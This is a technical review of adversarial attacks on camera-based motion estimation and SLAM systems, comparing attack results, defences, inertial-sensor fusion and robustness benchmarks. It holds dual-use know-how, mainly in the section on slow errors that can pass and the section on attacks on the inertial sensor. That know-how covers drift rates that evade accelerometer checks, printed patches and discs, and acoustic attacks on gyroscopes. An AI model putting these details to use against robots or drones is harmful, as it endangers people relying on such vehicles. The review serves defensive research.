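The training pushes all 3D points in VGGT's output towards the origin. Song and colleagues measured the damage by the Chamfer distance between the reconstructions with and without the attack. This distance is based on how far each point in one reconstruction lies from the nearest point in the other. The table gives results for scenes of eight images from CO3D, a dataset of everyday objects.

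| Change to the images | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.67 |
| One fixed pattern for all scenes | 0.67 |
| PGD, 10 steps for each scene | 1.89 |
| PGD, 20 steps for each scene | 1.96 |
| MVAP-G, one pass | 2.01 |

A single faint pattern applied to every scene affected VGGT no more than noise did, so VGGT seems to resist this kind of attack but not one that adapts to the scene. MVAP-G takes 50 to 500 milliseconds per scene, compared with 25 to 200 seconds for PGD, and this speed makes an attack on live video more plausible.

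The perturbations may be visible on smooth surfaces, although Song and colleagues call them imperceptible. The image quality they report, averaged over scenes of one, two and four images, corresponds to a typical change of about 8 grey levels, twice the limit in the strongest targeted attack on SC-Depth.

The attack's effect on VGGT-SLAM is hard to predict. Shrinking each reconstruction evenly would do little harm, because single-camera odometry can't determine absolute scale anyway and VGGT-SLAM estimates the relative scale of its submaps when it joins them. The harm depends on how much the attack distorts the camera poses within each submap. Song and colleagues report clear damage to the poses, but only in a chart of averages over 100 scenes of eight images each.

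Timing also limits the attack. MVAP-G uses all the images together, so an attacker who alters a camera's output would have to change the first image before the last one exists. VGGT-SLAM gathers a batch of keyframes before running the network, which would give enough time to an attacker with access to the computer, but not to one who can only reach the camera.

### A printed background for DUSt3R and MASt3R

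A printed pattern can mislead DUSt3R, the predecessor of MASt3R. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (Ding, Yu et al., 2025) places objects on a printed disc made of identical wedges. The disc looks the same each time the camera moves around it by one wedge, so the network estimates similar poses for cameras that are far apart.

Ding and colleagues optimised the slices on DUSt3R to make its estimates of two cameras' orientations as similar as possible, using only printable colours. In the physical test, five cameras photographed 24 small objects from 20 to 50 cm away. The disc disrupted DUSt3R and networks not used in the optimisation, including MASt3R.

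Even slices cut from an ordinary picture of a desktop did noticeable harm. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* reports that, in further tests on DUSt3R, woven fabric and tiled patterns had little effect in their original form but a strong effect when rearranged into a disc. The weakness is therefore largely perceptual aliasing, the same ambiguity that causes false loop closures in ORB-SLAM, although optimising the slices increased the damage.

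The disc should be less dangerous in ordinary odometry. A disc with eight slices would look the same after every 45-degree rotation. If a drone circled it by one degree between images, the images could in theory also match a movement of 46 degrees, but the smaller motion is much more plausible. The risk is greater when a system compares images taken far apart, as MASt3R-SLAM does to close loops.

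Related attacks on 3D reconstruction target both classical geometry and neural networks. *PoInit-of-View* (2026) attacks structure-from-motion, the classical way of computing camera poses and 3D points from a set of photographs. Subtle inconsistencies between the views corrupt the matches, the triangulated points and then the camera poses. The paper argues that this geometric stage is especially vulnerable. *AdvSplat* (2026) attacks networks that build a 3D scene in one pass, and uses PGD for its first experiment.

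### Defences

Neither Nemcovsky and colleagues nor Chawla and colleagues tested a defence, though Chawla and colleagues call for work on one. Their studies therefore do not measure how much accuracy on clean images an odometry network would lose if it were defended. Evidence from related tasks and from the attacks themselves allows only rough estimates of this loss.

One defence is to find the patch and mask it. The dark board in the TartanVO study roughly shows the effect of perfect masking, because a plain dark surface is close to a masked region. TartanVO's error would be about 26% of the distance, compared with 61% under the universal patch and 103% under a patch made for the particular flight. Masking would remove most of the damage if the program found the patch in every image.

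The drawback would be false alarms, in which the program masks a real billboard or patterned wall that TartanVO could have used. An attacker can also design a patch to escape detection. *Detection Defenses* (2023) calls such methods "an empty promise" against patches on optical-flow networks, which is discouraging for TartanVO because its first stage is an optical-flow network.

A detector can also raise an alarm without repairing the image. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* studies how such detectors could reduce the harm attacks do to a robot's place recognition. For odometry, an alarm would only help a vehicle that can track its motion another way or stop safely.

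Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, takes a lot of computation when the attack is a patch that works over a whole flight. Optimising a patch for one flight of 60 images takes 100 steps, each with 59 image pairs, or about 5,900 passes through TartanVO. Optimising a universal patch on 80 flights takes nearly half a million passes. This would have to be repeated during training, because a patch computed against an old version of the network may not work against the new one.

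*Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) applies adversarial training to the related task of depth estimation. This protection may not carry over to motion estimation, since Chawla and colleagues found that perturbations against either task hardly affect the other. *Resilient machine learning in space systems* (2022) concludes that networks that estimate a spacecraft's pose remain vulnerable and that defences need more work.

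The separation between depth and motion could help detect attacks. SC-Depth can already reconstruct one image from another using its estimated depth and motion. If an attack falsified only the motion, the reconstruction would no longer match the real image, and a program could detect this while the car was driving. If the attack reversed the yaw in a turn, the reconstruction would be off by twice the true rotation. With a focal length of 460 pixels and a rotation of one degree between images, that is about 16 pixels, which should be easy to detect in a textured scene.

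This check would not reduce clean accuracy, apart from false alarms when other vehicles move or the light changes. It is also the kind of geometric check on a learned estimate that TartanVO lacks. An adaptive attacker would try to mislead both networks at once, so that the false depth and false motion agreed. Chawla and colleagues attacked the networks only one at a time, so it is unclear how much harder a joint attack would be.

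## What the inertial sensor adds

An inertial sensor provides readings that no poster or screen can change, whereas the reconstruction check suggested for SC-Depth relies on images alone. However, almost none of the attacks described so far targeted a system that used an inertial sensor.

### Combining the two signals

ORB-SLAM3's inertial mode, VINS-Mono and OpenVINS are tightly coupled, meaning they combine image matches and inertial readings in one estimation problem. A loosely coupled system computes one motion from the images and another from the inertial sensor, then combines the two. A tightly coupled system estimates the camera's position $p$ and rotation $R$, and also its velocity $v$ and the biases of the gyroscope and accelerometer.

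Between image $i$ and the next image $j$, the program subtracts the estimated gyroscope bias $b_g$ from each gyroscope reading $\omega_k$ and chains the small rotations together. It treats the accelerometer readings similarly, after also removing gravity, to get the displacement $\Delta p$ caused by acceleration:

$$R_j = R_i \prod_k \exp\big((\omega_k - b_g)\,\Delta t\big), \qquad p_j = p_i + v_i T + \Delta p$$

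Here $\Delta t$ is the time between readings and $T$ the time between images. ORB-SLAM3 then looks for the motion that minimises

$$E = \sum_i \lVert r^I_i \rVert^2_{\Sigma_I} + \sum_{i,j} \rho\left(\lVert r_{ij} \rVert^2_{\Sigma}\right)$$

The inertial error $r^I_i$ is the difference between the estimated motion and the motion predicted from the inertial readings, and $r_{ij}$ is the reprojection error of point $j$ in image $i$. The program calculates $\Sigma_I$, the expected size of the inertial error, from the sensor's noise specification, so a misleading image can't directly reduce the weight of the inertial readings.

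Campos and colleagues use the Huber cost $\rho$ to limit only the image errors because inertial readings, unlike image points, can't be matched to the wrong thing. In OpenVINS, the Kalman filter predicts the motion from the inertial readings and then corrects the prediction with the images.

### Sudden errors stand out

Inertial readings improve on ORB-SLAM's constant-velocity prediction because they include any turn or acceleration since the last image. A better prediction allows a smaller search radius than the usual one, which Xu and colleagues give as 15 pixels. Most of the remaining error comes from the velocity estimate. An error of 0.1 metres per second in that estimate shifts the predicted position by about 3 mm after 33 milliseconds, or 0.3 pixels for a point 5 metres away and a focal length of 460 pixels. A gyroscope error of 0.01 radians per second adds about 0.15 pixels.

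Inertial prediction makes the dot pattern much less dangerous. In the earlier example, a match to the neighbouring dot could pass only if the expected position was off by at least 2.15 pixels, as after a sudden turn. With inertial prediction, the velocity estimate would have to be wrong by 0.7 metres per second for the same match to pass.

If every dot slipped anyway, the drone's estimated speed would fall from 5 to 3.5 metres per second between two images. That is a deceleration of 45 m/s², more than four times gravity, and a program could easily detect that the accelerometer had measured no such deceleration.

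The gyroscope can also reduce the number of samples RANSAC needs. The motion between two views has five unknowns, three for rotation and two for the direction of travel. If the gyroscope supplies the rotation, each sample needs only two matches instead of five. When 30% of the matches are correct, 49 two-match samples give a 99% chance that at least one contains only correct matches, compared with about 1,900 five-match samples.

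Knowing the rotation also rules out false motions that have the wrong rotation, but the choice among the rest still depends on how many matches support each one. On the bare wall, the poster's 300 matches still outnumber the 150 true ones, so a false sideways movement is chosen if the poster's matches agree on it. VINS-Mono doesn't use the two-match shortcut on each new image, because it fits a fundamental matrix to the image matches alone.

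A filter can instead test each match against the inertial prediction. It rejects a match with error $r$ if

$$r^\top \left(H P H^\top + \Sigma\right)^{-1} r > 5.99$$

where $P$ is the uncertainty of the predicted state and $H$ converts it to pixels. With one pixel of image noise and a prediction uncertain by half a pixel, the filter rejects errors above about 2.7 pixels. If the prediction is uncertain by 5 pixels, the limit rises to 12.5. *Robust Outlier-Adaptive Filtering for Vision-Aided Inertial Navigation* combines a chi-square test with a Student's t-distribution, which allows for more large errors than a normal distribution does.

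The inertial prediction quickly becomes uncertain after the system loses tracking. ORB-SLAM3 can rely on inertial data for up to five seconds, in which a velocity error of 0.1 metres per second produces a position error of 50 cm. A tilt error of 0.3 degrees adds 64 cm, because the program subtracts gravity in a slightly wrong direction. Together, these errors could shift the predicted image position of a point 5 metres away by about 100 pixels. An attacker who first makes the system lose tracking therefore has much more room for false matches.

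### Slow errors can pass

An accelerometer measures changes in velocity, so it gives the same readings on a hovering drone as on one moving at a constant 0.5 metres per second. The system therefore depends on the images to keep its velocity estimate correct over more than a few seconds.

Suppose a screen 5 metres away fills a hovering drone's view, and the picture on it suddenly starts sliding sideways at 0.5 metres per second. To follow the picture, the velocity estimate would have to jump by that amount between one image and the next. This implies an acceleration of 15 m/s², which clearly conflicts with the accelerometer reading.

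Suppose the picture starts at rest and accelerates at only 0.05 m/s². If the velocity estimate follows the images, each new image differs from the prediction by less than 0.01 pixels. After ten seconds, the estimated speed is wrong by 0.5 metres per second and the position by 2.5 metres.

There is still a mismatch of 0.05 m/s² with the accelerometer, but the system can attribute that to an accelerometer bias of the same size or a tilt error of 0.3 degrees. The optimisation penalises fast changes in the bias, so the system would absorb less of the mismatch with a good, well-calibrated sensor than with a cheap one or one that has just started. An attacker who reduced the false acceleration to 0.01 m/s² would need 22 seconds to cause the same 2.5-metre error.

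Research on GPS shows the same weakness. *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) analyses false GPS positions that drift away from the true ones at a constant speed. The drone's error can grow without limit even though its inertial sensor is intact. A slower drift is harder to detect but takes longer to do damage.

*Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature* (2024) tested an attack called REQUIEM on a drone's state estimator. When the drone was supposed to hold its position, REQUIEM moved it by an average of 17.72 metres before the attack became detectable. None of the simpler attacks in the comparison stayed hidden in every mission. Saha, Absur and Debroy (2025), in *Detection and Recovery of Adversarial Slow-Pose Drift in Offloaded Visual-Inertial Odometry*, describe a similar problem in virtual reality headsets that offload odometry to a server. An attacker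 on the server can add small pose errors that evade simple checks and accumulate. Neither study used misleading images.

How fast an error grows therefore matters more than its total size. The roadside posters could in theory turn the estimated heading by 1.7 degrees in 40 seconds, or about 0.04 degrees per second, which a system could mistake for gyroscope bias. The reversed-yaw attack on SC-Depth caused errors of up to about 1.8 degrees per image pair. At ten images per second, that is up to about 18 degrees per second, which even a cheap gyroscope would reveal.

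The Phantom Path attack is harder to assess because its video may already be moving when the system starts. The camera stands still, so the accelerometer measures no acceleration, just as it would if the false motion were real and its speed constant. But a single-camera system needs acceleration to determine scale, so it might not complete its inertial start-up. The same question arises for *DAP*, in which Zhang and Mori caused serious errors in feature-based visual odometry in simulation by moving the content of a patch in a fixed direction.

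The inertial sensor also does little against false loops. ORB-SLAM3's gravity check rejects a loop that would tilt the map, but a false loop between two identical whiteboards standing upright on a level floor passes the check.

### Evidence from moving objects

*VIODE* (2021) is useful here because it changes the images and leaves the inertial readings alone, though it uses moving objects instead of an attacker. Its simulated recordings repeat the same path while the number of moving objects increases. The study concludes that adding inertial data "does not necessarily guarantee robustness" and that a reliable system needs further information.

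*SRVIO* (2022) gives a more optimistic account of the extreme case in which a moving object fills the whole view. It reports that visual systems then diverge or fall back on their assumed motion, but that inertial data can help correct the error.

Several systems use the inertial prediction to find moving points. The system in *RGB-D Inertial Odometry for a Resource-Restricted Robot in Dynamic Environments* (2023) compares each point's position with the pose predicted from the inertial sensor and flags the point if the difference is too large. The check wrongly flagged some stable points and did not flag people who stood still. Leaving them unflagged does not harm the odometry, but a printed poster is also still, so the check would not flag it until its points were mismatched.

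*A Visual-Inertial Motion Prior SLAM for Dynamic Environments* (2025) combines a similar test with an epipolar check, which measures how far a match lies from its predicted line. It reduces the influence of suspicious points during optimisation. Neither system would detect a slow false motion that had already changed the velocity estimate.

In *RP-VIO*, Ram, Kharyal and colleagues (2021) rely on the geometry of flat surfaces, because a list of object types that might move can never be complete. They report clear improvements in scenes with many moving objects. But projection screens and posters are also flat, so relying on flat surfaces would not exclude them.

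### How networks combine images and inertial readings

VINet uses one network to turn a pair of images into a list of numbers and another to do the same with the inertial readings taken between them. It joins the two lists and passes them to a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps and outputs the motion. VINet never explicitly subtracts gravity or integrates acceleration, so it has to learn any such relation from its training data.

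SelectFusion adds a step that weighs the two signals. If $a_V$ are the numbers from the images and $a_I$ those from the inertial sensor, it computes

$$s_V = \sigma\left(W_V\,[a_V; a_I]\right), \qquad s_I = \sigma\left(W_I\,[a_V; a_I]\right)$$

where $W_V$ and $W_I$ are learned and $\sigma$ turns each result into a weight between 0 and 1. The network multiplies $a_V$ by $s_V$ and $a_I$ by $s_I$ before estimating the motion. In a stochastic version, it keeps or drops each number at random with learned probabilities.

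Chandio, Bashir and Anwar, in *Stealthy and Practical Multi-modal Attacks on Mixed Reality Tracking*, describe SelectFusion as a method for coping with noise, covered cameras, misaligned sensors and missing data. When one signal deteriorates, SelectFusion gives priority to the other. They say this protects it against single-sensor attacks that defeat VINet.

But these faults are accidental, and nothing forces the network to rely on the inertial signal when a sharp image is misleading. Because the formula for $s_I$ contains $a_V$, an attacker could in principle design an image that lowers the weight of the inertial readings. ORB-SLAM3's inertial weight doesn't depend on the image in this way.

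Newer systems replace the recurrent network with a transformer, which computes weights over a whole series of images and readings. With this longer history, the network could detect a slowly growing disagreement between the images and the accelerometer, but only if training rewards it for using that disagreement. The weights also depend on the images, so altered images can change them.

Hybrid systems can keep the inertial part independent of the images. *ICD-Net* (2025) adds constraints learned from inertial data to the optimiser of VINS-Fusion, a geometric system related to VINS-Mono. A network that receives only inertial readings has no image input to attack, and the optimiser still compares the network's output with the image matches.

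### Attacks on the inertial sensor

An attacker can also target the inertial sensor. Sound at the right frequency makes the moving parts inside it vibrate, which produces false readings. In *False Reality*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated this by adding oscillations to the gyroscope data of three geometric systems while leaving the images unchanged. The table gives the systems' mean position error in metres for an oscillation of 5 cycles per second.

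| System | No attack | Oscillation of 0.2 rad/s | Oscillation of 1.0 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM | 0.149 | 0.404 | 0.300 |
| VINS-Mono | 0.168 | 0.517 | 0.831 |
| Kimera-VIO | 0.161 | 0.175 | 0.418 |

Faster oscillations usually did much less harm. An oscillation of 0.2 radians per second swings the computed angle by about 0.7 degrees at 5 cycles per second, but by only 0.09 degrees at 40. The systems' Huber cost does not protect against these oscillations if it applies only to image errors, as in ORB-SLAM3.

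Most of the published mean absolute errors are larger than the corresponding root mean square errors, which is impossible for the same data, so some labels are probably swapped. ORB-SLAM's error also falls as the oscillation gets stronger, which suggests that chance affected the results.

Jiang and colleagues then aimed an ultrasonic speaker at four real headsets. The attack shifted the position estimate in 68 of 80 attempts and worked from up to 2.2 metres away. On a headset mounted on a mannequin, the estimated position moved backwards at about 0.25 metres per second. The camera images should have conflicted with this estimated motion, but the study describes head tracking both as visual-inertial and as dependent on a single sensor, so the cameras' role is unclear.

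*Siren Song* (2025) also attacked headsets with sound and simulated the effects on ORB-SLAM3. The inertial sensor is therefore both an additional check and an additional target, although attacking it requires different equipment.

### An attack on both signals

Chandio and colleagues attacked SelectFusion, a complete learned visual-inertial system that they trained on about 2.5 hours of recordings from a HoloLens 2 headset. Their attacker uses a malicious app to drop, repeat or shift images and uses sound to scale or reverse the inertial readings. The attack runs only while both signals are steady, so that the changes look like ordinary fluctuations.

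Attacking one signal alone had little effect, even when the attack was severe. Attacking both together caused a larger error than the sum of the separate errors. In runs of ten consecutive frames, the combined attack shifted the estimated position by 32 metres and the orientation by 1.5 radians (86 degrees).

This is the best available evidence that learned fusion can limit the damage from bad images when the inertial data is intact. It is weak evidence about posters or adversarial patterns, because dropping or repeating images doesn't create a convincing false scene. The headset also recorded unusually few inertial readings, only 12 to 20 per second, or about one per image, whereas the recordings that Jiang and colleagues used had 100 or 200 per second. The study includes no geometric system, so it can't show which design is safer.

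### The missing test

The table shows how the main attack studies treated inertial data.

| Study | System attacked | Inertial data |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Five classical SLAM systems | Unclear, since ORB-SLAM3 and SVO Pro can also run with it |
| Xu and colleagues | ORB-SLAM2, DynaSLAM, ORB-SLAM3 | None reported |
| Ebine and colleagues | ORB-SLAM3 | None |
| Zhang and Mori | Feature-based visual odometry | None reported |
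| Gkeka and colleagues | GCN-SLAM, DXSLAM | None |
| Nemcovsky and colleagues | TartanVO | None |
| Chawla and colleagues | SC-Depth | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | ORB-SLAM, VINS-Mono, Kimera-VIO | Falsified, with unchanged images |
| Chandio and colleagues | SelectFusion | Falsified alone and together with the images |

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a misleading texture against a complete visual-inertial system, geometric or learned. The errors measured with posters, projections and patches therefore come from visual odometry and visual SLAM. They may overstate the danger to a drone that also uses its inertial sensor, especially when an attack causes sudden errors.

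Ebine and colleagues recommend inertial data as a defence but didn't test it, although their camera, an Intel RealSense D435i, contains an inertial sensor. Xu and colleagues also recommend combining sensors, but warn that this works only if most of the sensors are correct. With one camera and one inertial sensor, there is no majority when they disagree. *Attack Detection and Countermeasures for Autonomous Navigation* proposes comparing the two to detect falsified data, which can raise an alarm without identifying which sensor is wrong.

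The inertial sensor probably helps geometric systems and hybrids with an explicit inertial term more predictably than it helps end-to-end networks. In the explicit systems, the inertial term penalizes a sudden false motion no matter how the attacker changes the image. This advantage is inferred from how the systems work and has not been measured under attack. It also shrinks as the false motion gets slower, because both designs use images to correct the velocity used for the next prediction.

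## Whether the two kinds of system have been compared fairly

The studies that attacked odometry targeted either geometric systems or learned ones, so none shows how both respond to the same misleading images. The closest to a side-by-side test is SLAM Adversarial Lab, software by Hefny and colleagues that runs classical and learned SLAM systems on the same degraded recordings. Its disturbances, which include rain, fog, cracked lenses and dropped frames, are not chosen to mislead a particular system.

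### Rain, dirt and cracked lenses

Hefny and colleagues ran ORB-SLAM3 on one short recording from each of three data sets, alongside two other systems each time. The table gives some of the results as trajectory errors in centimetres, averaged over three runs. S3PO-GS and GigaSLAM build their maps from 3D Gaussians, small translucent blobs that a program can render as an image.

| Recording and worst disturbance | System | Input | Clean | Disturbed |
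|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 200 mm/h of rain | ORB-SLAM3 | Stereo | 13 | 17 |
| | S3PO-GS | One camera | 110 | 135 |
| | GigaSLAM | One camera | 27 | 79 |
| Driving, rain and motion blur | ORB-SLAM3 | Stereo | 13 | 36 |
| | S3PO-GS | One camera | 110 | 351 |
| | GigaSLAM | One camera | 27 | 819 |
| Desk, dirty lens | ORB-SLAM3 | Colour and depth | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| | MASt3R-SLAM | One camera | 1.7 | 2.2 |
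| | DROID-SLAM | One camera | 11.4 | 12.1 |
| Desk, cracked lens | ORB-SLAM3 | Colour and depth | 1.0 | 17.1 |
| | MASt3R-SLAM | One camera | 1.7 | 8.8 |
| | DROID-SLAM | One camera | 11.4 | 10.9 |
| Drone, half the images dropped | ORB-SLAM3 | Stereo | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| | VGGT-SLAM | One camera | 17.6 | 19.4 |

Outdoors, ORB-SLAM3 was fairly stable and always the most accurate of the three, except in fog at night. With a visibility of 24 metres its error was 0.304 metres, and with 21 metres it was 28.255 metres. The fog model helps to explain why so small a change could matter. A point at distance $d$ keeps a share

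$$t = e^{-3.912\,d/V}$$

of its contrast when the visibility is $V$. Suppose a corner differs from its surroundings by 100 grey levels in clear air and the detector needs 20. It then remains detectable up to $0.41V$, which is 9.9 metres in the thinner fog and 8.6 metres in the denser one. ORB-SLAM3 loses only an eighth of its range, but if it was already close to the minimum number of matches, that could be enough to break tracking. Hefny and colleagues report averages, so it is unclear whether all three runs failed.

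They also tested the feature step separately. In 200 mm/h of rain, a tracker using ORB features found no usable matches, while one using SuperPoint followed each point for an average of 5.2 images, compared with 7.9 in dry weather. But the complete ORB-SLAM3 system finished the driving recording at the same rain intensity with an error of 17 cm. Heavy video compression also made the ORB tracker fail but not ORB-SLAM3. The difference is probably due to ORB-SLAM3's search near predicted positions and its second camera. A failure in a test of features alone, such as the patch attack on SuperPoint by Pao and colleagues, is therefore a poor guide to how a complete system will perform.

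### Different cameras, different starting errors

In the table, ORB-SLAM3 always has a second camera or a depth sensor, while the learned systems have one camera. Either one gives ORB-SLAM3 the distance to nearby points in every image, so the scale of its path can't drift.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Benchmarking and Robust Learning for Noise-Free Ego-Motion and 3D Reconstruction*, ran the learned system GO-SLAM with and without depth images. On clean input, the single-camera version was slightly better, with an error of 0.39 cm against 0.46 cm. The version with depth was better when the researchers degraded the colour images. When they added noise to the depth images, its error rose to 3.78 cm and it fell behind the single-camera version again. Because the choice of sensor alone can change how accurate one program is, comparing different programs on different sensors can't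 isolate the effect of learning.

Comparing percentage increases also favours systems that start with a large error. Dirt on the lens raised ORB-SLAM3's error by 484% and DROID-SLAM's by 6%. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the dirt added about 5.9 cm to ORB-SLAM3's 1.0 cm. Adding 5.9 cm to DROID-SLAM's 11.4 cm in the same way would give 12.8 cm, close to the 12.1 cm that Hefny and colleagues measured. The dirt may therefore have disturbed both systems almost equally.

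The cracked lens is different because it added about 17 cm to ORB-SLAM3's error but none to DROID-SLAM's. The same increase would have raised DROID-SLAM's error to 20.6 cm. A crack stays at the same pixels in every image, so its corners all match from one image to the next as if the camera were standing still. Among the disturbances in SLAM Adversarial Lab, this is the closest to the coordinated false matches an attacker wants. DROID-SLAM may have learned to give such regions little weight.

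That result comes from a single recording, on which DROID-SLAM did unusually badly even with clean input. Its error there was 11.4 cm, three times the average that Maggio and colleagues list for it on nine recordings from the same collection. Hefny and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled the single-camera paths before measuring their error, and a scale error could explain part of the gap.

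### A benchmark with a different result

Robust-Ego3D, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, covers 124 kinds and levels of disturbance in virtual rooms. They tested five learned systems that build dense maps, with ORB-SLAM3 for reference, and ran each test three times in each of eight rooms.

Most of the learned systems tolerated noise, blur and other damage to the colour images fairly well, while ORB-SLAM3 suffered severe tracking loss. With fast camera motion, however, ORB-SLAM3 coped better than the systems that rely on Gaussians or on neural radiance fields, which are networks that store a scene's colour and density. GO-SLAM also coped, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its bundle adjustment and loop closure.

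The systems that failed estimate a pose by rendering their map from a guessed position and adjusting the guess until the rendered image matches the camera image. This works only if the guess starts close. SplaTAM, one of these systems, had an average error of 0.36 cm on clean videos when it assumed steady motion and 5.68 cm when it didn't. Giving it five times as many adjustment steps increased the error to 15.30 cm.

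Xu and colleagues then built a hybrid called CorrGS, which uses a learned matcher to find matches between the rendered and real images, then aligns them geometrically. On videos with ten times the original motion between images, the average error was 263 cm for SplaTAM and 3.6 cm for CorrGS. So for fast motion, the useful distinction is whether a system matches points, which both classical and learned systems can do.

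The two benchmarks seem to disagree about ORB-SLAM3, which kept tracking in heavy rain in one and lost track when images were corrupted in the other. They used different disturbances, places and sensors, so both results can be right. Even without an attacker, there is no single answer to which kind of system is more robust in bad conditions.

### Why bad weather says little about an attacker

A weather test measures how a system does on average, or at one chosen severity. An attack test looks for the worst case. If $e$ is the system's error on an image sequence $x$, and $\delta$ a disturbance, the two quantities are

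$$R_{weather} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim W}\left[e(x+\delta)\right], \qquad R_{attack} = \max_{\delta\in S}\, e(x+\delta)$$

where $W$ describes the weather that occurs and $S$ the changes an attacker may make. A system can have a low average and a very high maximum. Suppose one pattern in a million makes a system fail badly. If Robust-Ego3D tested one random pattern in each of its 2,976 runs per system (124 settings, 24 runs each), the chance of encountering a bad one would be 0.3%. An attacker who can compute gradients doesn't need luck, because each step points towards such a pattern.

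SLAM Adversarial Lab includes a search for the point of failure. It tests a mild and a severe setting, then the midpoint, and keeps halving the interval between the last success and the last failure. But this search varies only one number, such as visibility in metres, whereas the pattern that Nemcovsky and colleagues optimised against TartanVO had 860,160 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel at a resolution of 640 × 448.

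Experiments on image classifiers also show a gap between random noise and adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise as large as the planned perturbations, and these networks still misclassified 86 to 90% of the attacked digits. A network trained on attacked digits misclassified 18%. The TartanVO study shows the same gap for odometry, since its scrambled patches were harmless.

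Only Chen and colleagues directly compare the effects of weather and attack on the same odometry systems. The table gives their poster-test errors in metres.

| System | Sunshine | Light rain | Sunshine with posters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM2 | 2.59 | 14.10 | 10.27 |
| DynaSLAM | 3.63 | 14.11 | 11.50 |
| ORB-SLAM3 | 2.59 | 10.82 | 9.40 |
| pl-SVO | 9.32 | 14.01 | 16.28 |
| SVO Pro | 14.20 | 20.90 | 19.57 |

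Rain predicts the effect of the posters less well than the ratios to the error in sunshine suggest. Those ratios put the systems in almost the same order for both conditions, with ORB-SLAM2 the most affected. But both ratios have the same denominator, which is small for the first three systems and large for the other two, so they would tend to agree anyway. In metres, rain added between 4.7 (pl-SVO) and 11.5 (ORB-SLAM2) to the error, while the posters added between 5.4 and 7.9. Rain affected pl-SVO the least, yet the posters added slightly more to its error than to ORB-SLAM3's.

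In heavy rain, only ORB-SLAM3 and SVO Pro kept tracking, and both lost track when there were also posters. No one has tested whether learned systems that tolerate rain also tolerate posters.

### The attack studies in one table

The table lists studies that attacked a motion-estimation system with misleading images and reported its error with and without the attack. It omits the moving picture of Ebine and colleagues because the displacements are probably not in metres.

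| Study and target | Attacker's knowledge | Share of image | What the attack was optimised for | Setting | Sensors | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: ORB-SLAM3, car | Grey-box | Not given | Texture of the poster | Physical | Camera, mode unclear | 7.6–13.9 m | 13.1–25.4 m |
| Chen and colleagues: ORB-SLAM3, recordings | Grey-box | About 1.4% on KITTI | Texture of the patch | Digital | Recorded images | 1.6–9.3 m | 8.4–31.1 m |
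| Gkeka and colleagues: GCN-SLAM, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | Black-box | 100% | Error of an image classifier | Digital | Colour and depth camera | 0.02–0.33 m | 0.03–0.52 m, up to 76% of images lost |
| Chawla and colleagues: SC-Depth, 4 grey levels | White-box | 100% | The network's own motion estimate | Digital | One camera | At most 0.1° per image pair | At most 1.8° per image pair |
| Nemcovsky and colleagues: TartanVO, simulation | White-box | 22.2% | TartanVO's position error | Simulated | One camera, true step length | 26% of distance | 61% of distance |
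| Nemcovsky and colleagues: TartanVO, real images | White-box | 8.8% | TartanVO's position error | Digital | One camera, true step length | 15% of distance | 19% of distance |

The fourth column shows the most important difference. Chen and colleagues did not run a SLAM system while optimising their posters, and tested only the finished posters on ORB-SLAM3. Their network for adapting a poster to its surroundings makes images with the poster differ from images without it, while keeping consecutive images of the poster alike. The GCN-SLAM attack was also indirect, because it used a classifier's error.

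The TartanVO patch, by contrast, was adjusted over 100 rounds to increase the same error that the study reports. None of these studies attacked ORB-SLAM3 in this way, so the errors in the first two rows may understate how badly it can do. The attack on TartanVO also had other advantages, including a patch that covered about 16 times as much of the image as the one pasted into KITTI.

### Ratios that can't be ranked

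Ranking the systems by the ratio of attacked error to clean error is meaningless. By that measure, SC-Depth would come last with an 18-fold increase, TartanVO would be in the middle with a factor of 2.4, and ORB-SLAM3 with the car would look safest at 1.4 to 1.8.

The three figures measure different things. SC-Depth's is the error between two consecutive images, TartanVO's is the error in position at the end of a ten-metre flight, and ORB-SLAM3's is an average over a whole drive. Errors that cancel over a drive count fully in SC-Depth's figure but hardly at all in ORB-SLAM3's.

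A large clean error also makes an attack look weak when its effect is expressed as a ratio. On the campus course, the posters added 4.2 metres to ORB-SLAM3's error, multiplying it by 1.4. If ORB-SLAM3 had drifted by the usual 1% on an 80-metre course, its clean error would have been 0.8 metres, and the same addition would have multiplied it by 6.3. TartanVO's patch added 35 percentage points to a clean error of 26%. The same addition to a clean error of 5% would multiply it by eight.

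Error ratios can also mislead when a system loses track in some images. ORB-SLAM3's error on the campus course and GCN-SLAM's on the recording of a turning camera both rose by a factor of 1.4, but ORB-SLAM3 kept tracking throughout, while GCN-SLAM had stopped tracking in three quarters of the images.

Comparisons within one study, such as TartanVO with patches of different sizes, are safer because the flights and the measure stay the same. Even then, the added error in metres or percentage points is more informative than the ratio.

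### When a failed attack proves nothing

If a researcher tried to treat both kinds of system equally by running PGD on ORB-SLAM3 exactly as Nemcovsky and colleagues ran it on TartanVO, the attack would leave the image unchanged even after 100 steps, because ORB's threshold decisions have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The attacked error would equal the clean error, and ORB-SLAM3 would appear perfectly robust even though it had never been tested on a perturbed image.

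Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe this trap in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Attacks designed to get around this problem completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

Gradient-based attacks can fail on both geometric and learned odometry systems because the gradients are missing or unreliable. In ORB-SLAM3, ORB's thresholds remove the gradient, and RANSAC's random samples change it from run to run. DROID-SLAM repeats its correction and bundle adjustment steps many times, and the gradient can vanish or explode over this long chain of calculations. A failed PGD attack on DROID-SLAM would therefore need the same scrutiny as one on ORB-SLAM3.

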